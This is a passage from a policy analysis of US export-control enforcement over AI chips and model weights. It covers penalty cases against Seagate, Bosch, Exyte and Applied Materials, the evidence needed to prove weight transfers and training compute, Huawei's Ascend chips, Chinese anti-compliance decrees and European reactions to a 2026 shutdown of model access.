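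The Entity List is more flexible because BIS can use it against a company that has broken no rule. The government needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. In its May 2025 policy statement on training, BIS warned that it might list foreign parties on this basis (Baker McKenzie, 2025). BIS could therefore cut off a laboratory it suspected of training models for a foreign military, without having to prove where any weights had gone.

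### Disk drives, sensors and car software

BIS's largest standalone administrative penalty was for violations of the product rule it wrote for Huawei. In April 2023, BIS (2023) announced that Seagate, a Californian maker of hard disk drives, and its Singapore affiliate would pay $300 million for supplying Huawei without a licence. Between August 2020 and September 2021 they had sold Huawei about 7.4 million foreign-made drives, worth $1.1 billion, and BIS counted 429 violations. The fine was about 27 per cent of the sales but more than twice BIS's estimate of the profit. Seagate also accepted several years of audits and a five-year denial order, which BIS suspended.

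The case against Seagate was easy to bring because the company had said publicly that it would keep selling to Huawei, and its headquarters were within reach of US courts.

Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, is a better test of enforcement abroad. According to BIS (2026), it agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36.2 million penalty for selling Huawei $72.4 million of foreign-made sensors and car software over four years. Mondaq's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that Bosch's pre-tax profit on the sales was about $11.4 million. The Justice Department chose not to prosecute, partly because Bosch had disclosed the sales itself and added 66 people to its compliance staff.

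BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) shows how broadly BIS applies the product rule. Most of the sensor models contained parts that Bosch had made in Germany on another non-American company's machines, which were direct products of listed US technology. The software was firmware for securing a car's electronics, and a Bosch subsidiary had tested each release on microcontrollers that were also direct products of listed US technology. Testing counts as production under the EAR, so BIS treated the microcontrollers as a major component of the "plant" that produced the software. BIS thus based its jurisdiction over a computer file on the hardware used to produce it, much as it had done for weights in section 734.9(l). Bosch settled, so no court has reviewed this reasoning.

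BIS has also pursued much smaller sums. In January 2026 Exyte, another German company, agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Shanghai affiliate had a local distributor deliver 884 ordinary parts to a listed Chinese chip maker. The parts were worth $2.85 million and already in China, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026). A month later the American company Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over chip-making equipment sent to China through South Korea. BIS described that sum as the statutory maximum, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026).

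Two of these four companies are American, and the two German ones reported themselves. The cases are good evidence that BIS can fine large companies over goods made abroad, but they show little about what it could do to a laboratory that has no American business and does not report itself.

### What BIS would have to prove about a model

A copy of a model's weights can cross a border in minutes without the paperwork that physical goods generate. Shipments of seven million disk drives leave invoices, shipping papers and customs entries. In the Bosch case, BIS could also draw on warnings from suppliers. An assembly company wrote in September 2020 that its equipment probably brought Bosch's products under the rule, and in February 2021 the maker of the production machines asked Bosch to certify that it would not use them for Huawei's orders.

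To enforce a revived version of 4E091, BIS would have to show that closed weights had been transferred, that training them had taken at least 10^26 operations, and that chips subject to the EAR had been essential to the training. The weights normally contain no record of which chips were used or how many operations the training took.

The chips are the easiest part of enforcement, because a cluster of 30,000 has to be bought, delivered, installed and powered. Sales records and serial numbers can show what went into the building. At roughly one megawatt per 758 H100s, the cluster would also draw about 40 megawatts, so its electricity bills would show when it was busy, but not whether it was training one large model, training several small ones or answering customers' questions.

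Counting the operations is harder. If a developer publishes the number of weights and training tokens, anyone can estimate the total with the usual formula, but developers of closed models often keep those figures secret. Investigators would then have to estimate it from the cluster. Suppose they know that it had 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and that training lasted between 100 and 130 days at between 30 and 45 per cent efficiency. The total could be anything from 7.8 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so they could not say whether 4E091 applied. It would be much easier to prove that it applied to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations.

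The developer's own records would settle most of these doubts. Training logs show how much data the model processed, scheduling software records which machines ran the job, and engineers know both. US prosecutors can demand these records from an American cloud provider. They would usually need help from the Japanese government, the company or a former employee to get them for a cluster in Osaka.

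To prove the transfer, investigators could compare the developer's weights with those of the suspected copy. Two separate training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same billions of numbers, and a lightly fine-tuned copy is still recognisably close to the original. But investigators would need both sets of weights. If they could only query the suspected copy over the internet, similar answers would be weaker evidence, because the customer might have trained its own model on the original's output.

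BIS can avoid part of this problem by putting conditions on chip sales. When it eased chip sales to China in January 2026, it asked for commitments that cloud companies receiving the chips would not transfer weights trained on them, according to a July 2026 analysis on Mondaq. To show that a company had broken this commitment, BIS would need evidence that the weights were trained on those chips and transferred, but not of how many operations the training took.

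### Huawei's chips and China's published models

A developer could also try to escape US jurisdiction by training on Chinese chips. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on 13 May, BIS warned that Chinese chips powerful enough to fall under entry 3A090 had probably been developed or produced in violation of US export controls. Anyone who used them therefore risked violating General Prohibition 10, which bans dealing in an item while knowing of a violation connected with it. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) identified Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as the main targets. BIS said it would not pursue companies that obtained a chip only to test or analyse it.

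BIS takes the view that a Malaysian company that replaces its Nvidia chips with Ascends is still exposed to US law. It soon softened its warning by removing a statement that using the chips "anywhere in the world" might have consequences (Fortune, 2025), though General Prohibition 10 did not change. The warning may well deter a Malaysian bank with a branch in New York, but a Chinese laboratory that already cannot buy the best American chips has much less to fear from it.

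Public evidence is mixed on whether Chinese chips can support training at the frontier. In April 2025 Huawei's researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. That is about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or about a tenth of the threshold in 4E091. Four months later the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, had persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. Huawei has had time since both reports to improve its chips and software.

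Foreign companies can also avoid most of the training by starting from published Chinese weights. The analysis on Mondaq gives some idea of their spread:

- Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models.
- Users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and developers based about 40 per cent of new derivative models on the Hugging Face platform on them.
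- The Emirati reasoning model K2 Think is built on Qwen, and Singapore's main national model has moved to a Qwen base.

US government evaluators judged the published Chinese model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi that is content to be six months behind needs far fewer chips than one training a rival to the best American models from scratch. But it does need some, and according to the analysis, every credible national AI programme outside the United States and China still relies on Nvidia hardware.

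### China's orders not to comply

The Chinese Commerce Ministry responded to the Huawei guidance on 21 May 2025. It warned that anyone who carried out the American restrictions or helped to enforce them risked breaking Chinese law and would "bear corresponding legal liabilities" (quoted in Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*).

China has since given such threats more legal force. In April 2026 its State Council issued Decree No. 835, on what it considers unlawful claims of jurisdiction by foreign states. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) explains that the Ministry of Justice can now order people not to comply with a foreign measure. The government can put violators on a "malicious entity list", freeze their assets, fine them or forbid transfers of data to them. Chinese companies harmed by a foreign measure can also sue those who enforce it,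 according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

A companion decree, No. 834, covers supply chains. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) warns that a company could face an investigation for ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions. The decree also subjects supplier audits and questionnaires in China to closer scrutiny, but does not ban them. This could make it harder for companies to get the information BIS wants about data-centre customers and their owners.

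Suppose the Osaka company rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese robotics firm and also sells electronics through a subsidiary in Shanghai. If it keeps the customer without a licence, it risks losing access to American technology. If it ends the contract because of the US rule, Chinese authorities could investigate it and restrict its business in China.

Chinese authorities have begun to use these powers, though in other fields. In May 2026 the Commerce Ministry issued its first order under older blocking rules from 2021, forbidding people in China to comply with US sanctions on five oil refineries (Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026)). The Ministry of Justice has applied the new rules to two EU investigations, of the security-equipment maker Nuctech and the retailer JD.com, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up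 with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) reports that the Nuctech decision concerned EU demands for records kept in China. BIS would also have to look in China for a Chinese developer's training logs. Morrison Foerster adds that Chinese courts have accepted several suits for damages against foreign business partners.

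China can also retaliate directly. In August 2026 it tightened export controls on drones and drone parts bound for the United States and barred six US entities from doing business with anyone in China. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called these countermeasures "overall restrained" and threatened more if Washington added new restrictions.

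### European reactions to the June 2026 shutdown

European governments have not told their companies to disobey US chip controls. The EU's 1996 blocking law covers certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, not chip controls. After the June 2026 directive, European leaders mostly asked for access to Anthropic's models to be restored and promised to depend less on American suppliers.

The G7 summit in France opened three days after the directive. President Macron called the American decision "strictly nationalist", although he thought it a "good thing" that US officials took the dangers of advanced models seriously, and he promised more money for French AI (Newsday (2026)). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter (2026), *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners"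 scheme to give other countries access.

The EU said the episode showed its need for "technological sovereignty", Semafor reported in *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the shutdown in *Dependence Day?* as the moment when a long-discussed "kill switch" became real.

These complaints were about American models, but buyers of American chips could draw the same lesson. Acting on it would take them much longer than switching models, because Europe's planned AI "gigafactories" will need huge numbers of advanced processors, and Nvidia is the obvious supplier.

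### How long the leverage lasts

So far, companies that depend on US technology have usually complied, including some that BIS never had to punish. Western Digital and Japan's Toshiba, Seagate's only competitors in hard disk drives, publicly stopped selling to Huawei when the product rule took effect. Several of Bosch's suppliers explained the rule to Bosch and asked it to confirm that it was complying. In June 2023 a manufacturer that Bosch was considering told Bosch that no product containing the manufacturer's parts could go to Huawei without authorisation, and mentioned the Seagate fine as background.

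Bosch nevertheless kept selling to Huawei for another 15 months. In August 2020 a compliance employee in Germany had wrongly told managers that products with less than 25 per cent American content were exempt, confusing the product rule with the de minimis rule. Managers kept relying on that advice despite repeated warnings. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees at the time, but only one person in its American compliance team worked mainly on US export controls. A developer asked to trace its weights back through its chips to a foundry's machines could make a similar mistake without meaning to break the law.

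Complying was also fairly simple for these companies, which had to stop selling to one named customer. Others could see whether they had stopped. Under a revived weights control, a laboratory would have to give up transfers that others would probably not notice.

The threat to withhold chips works best on a developer that wants the next generation. The Emirati laboratory can't easily replace Nvidia and may need BIS's permission for each large order, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with BIS. But if BIS cuts it off after delivery, the laboratory can keep using the chips it has, probably for years, though repairs and spare parts will become harder to get. It could finish the model it was training and send the weights anywhere.

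Huawei is the best evidence of how enforcement fares in the longer run. In 2020 BIS wrote a product rule to cut it off from foreign-made chips, and five years later BIS was warning companies around the world not to use the AI chips Huawei had designed. Few other companies have engineers like Huawei's or the Chinese government's backing, so most foreign developers will probably depend on American technology for some years yet. They will have less reason to obey US rules once Huawei or another supplier outside US control can sell them enough good chips to train the models they want.
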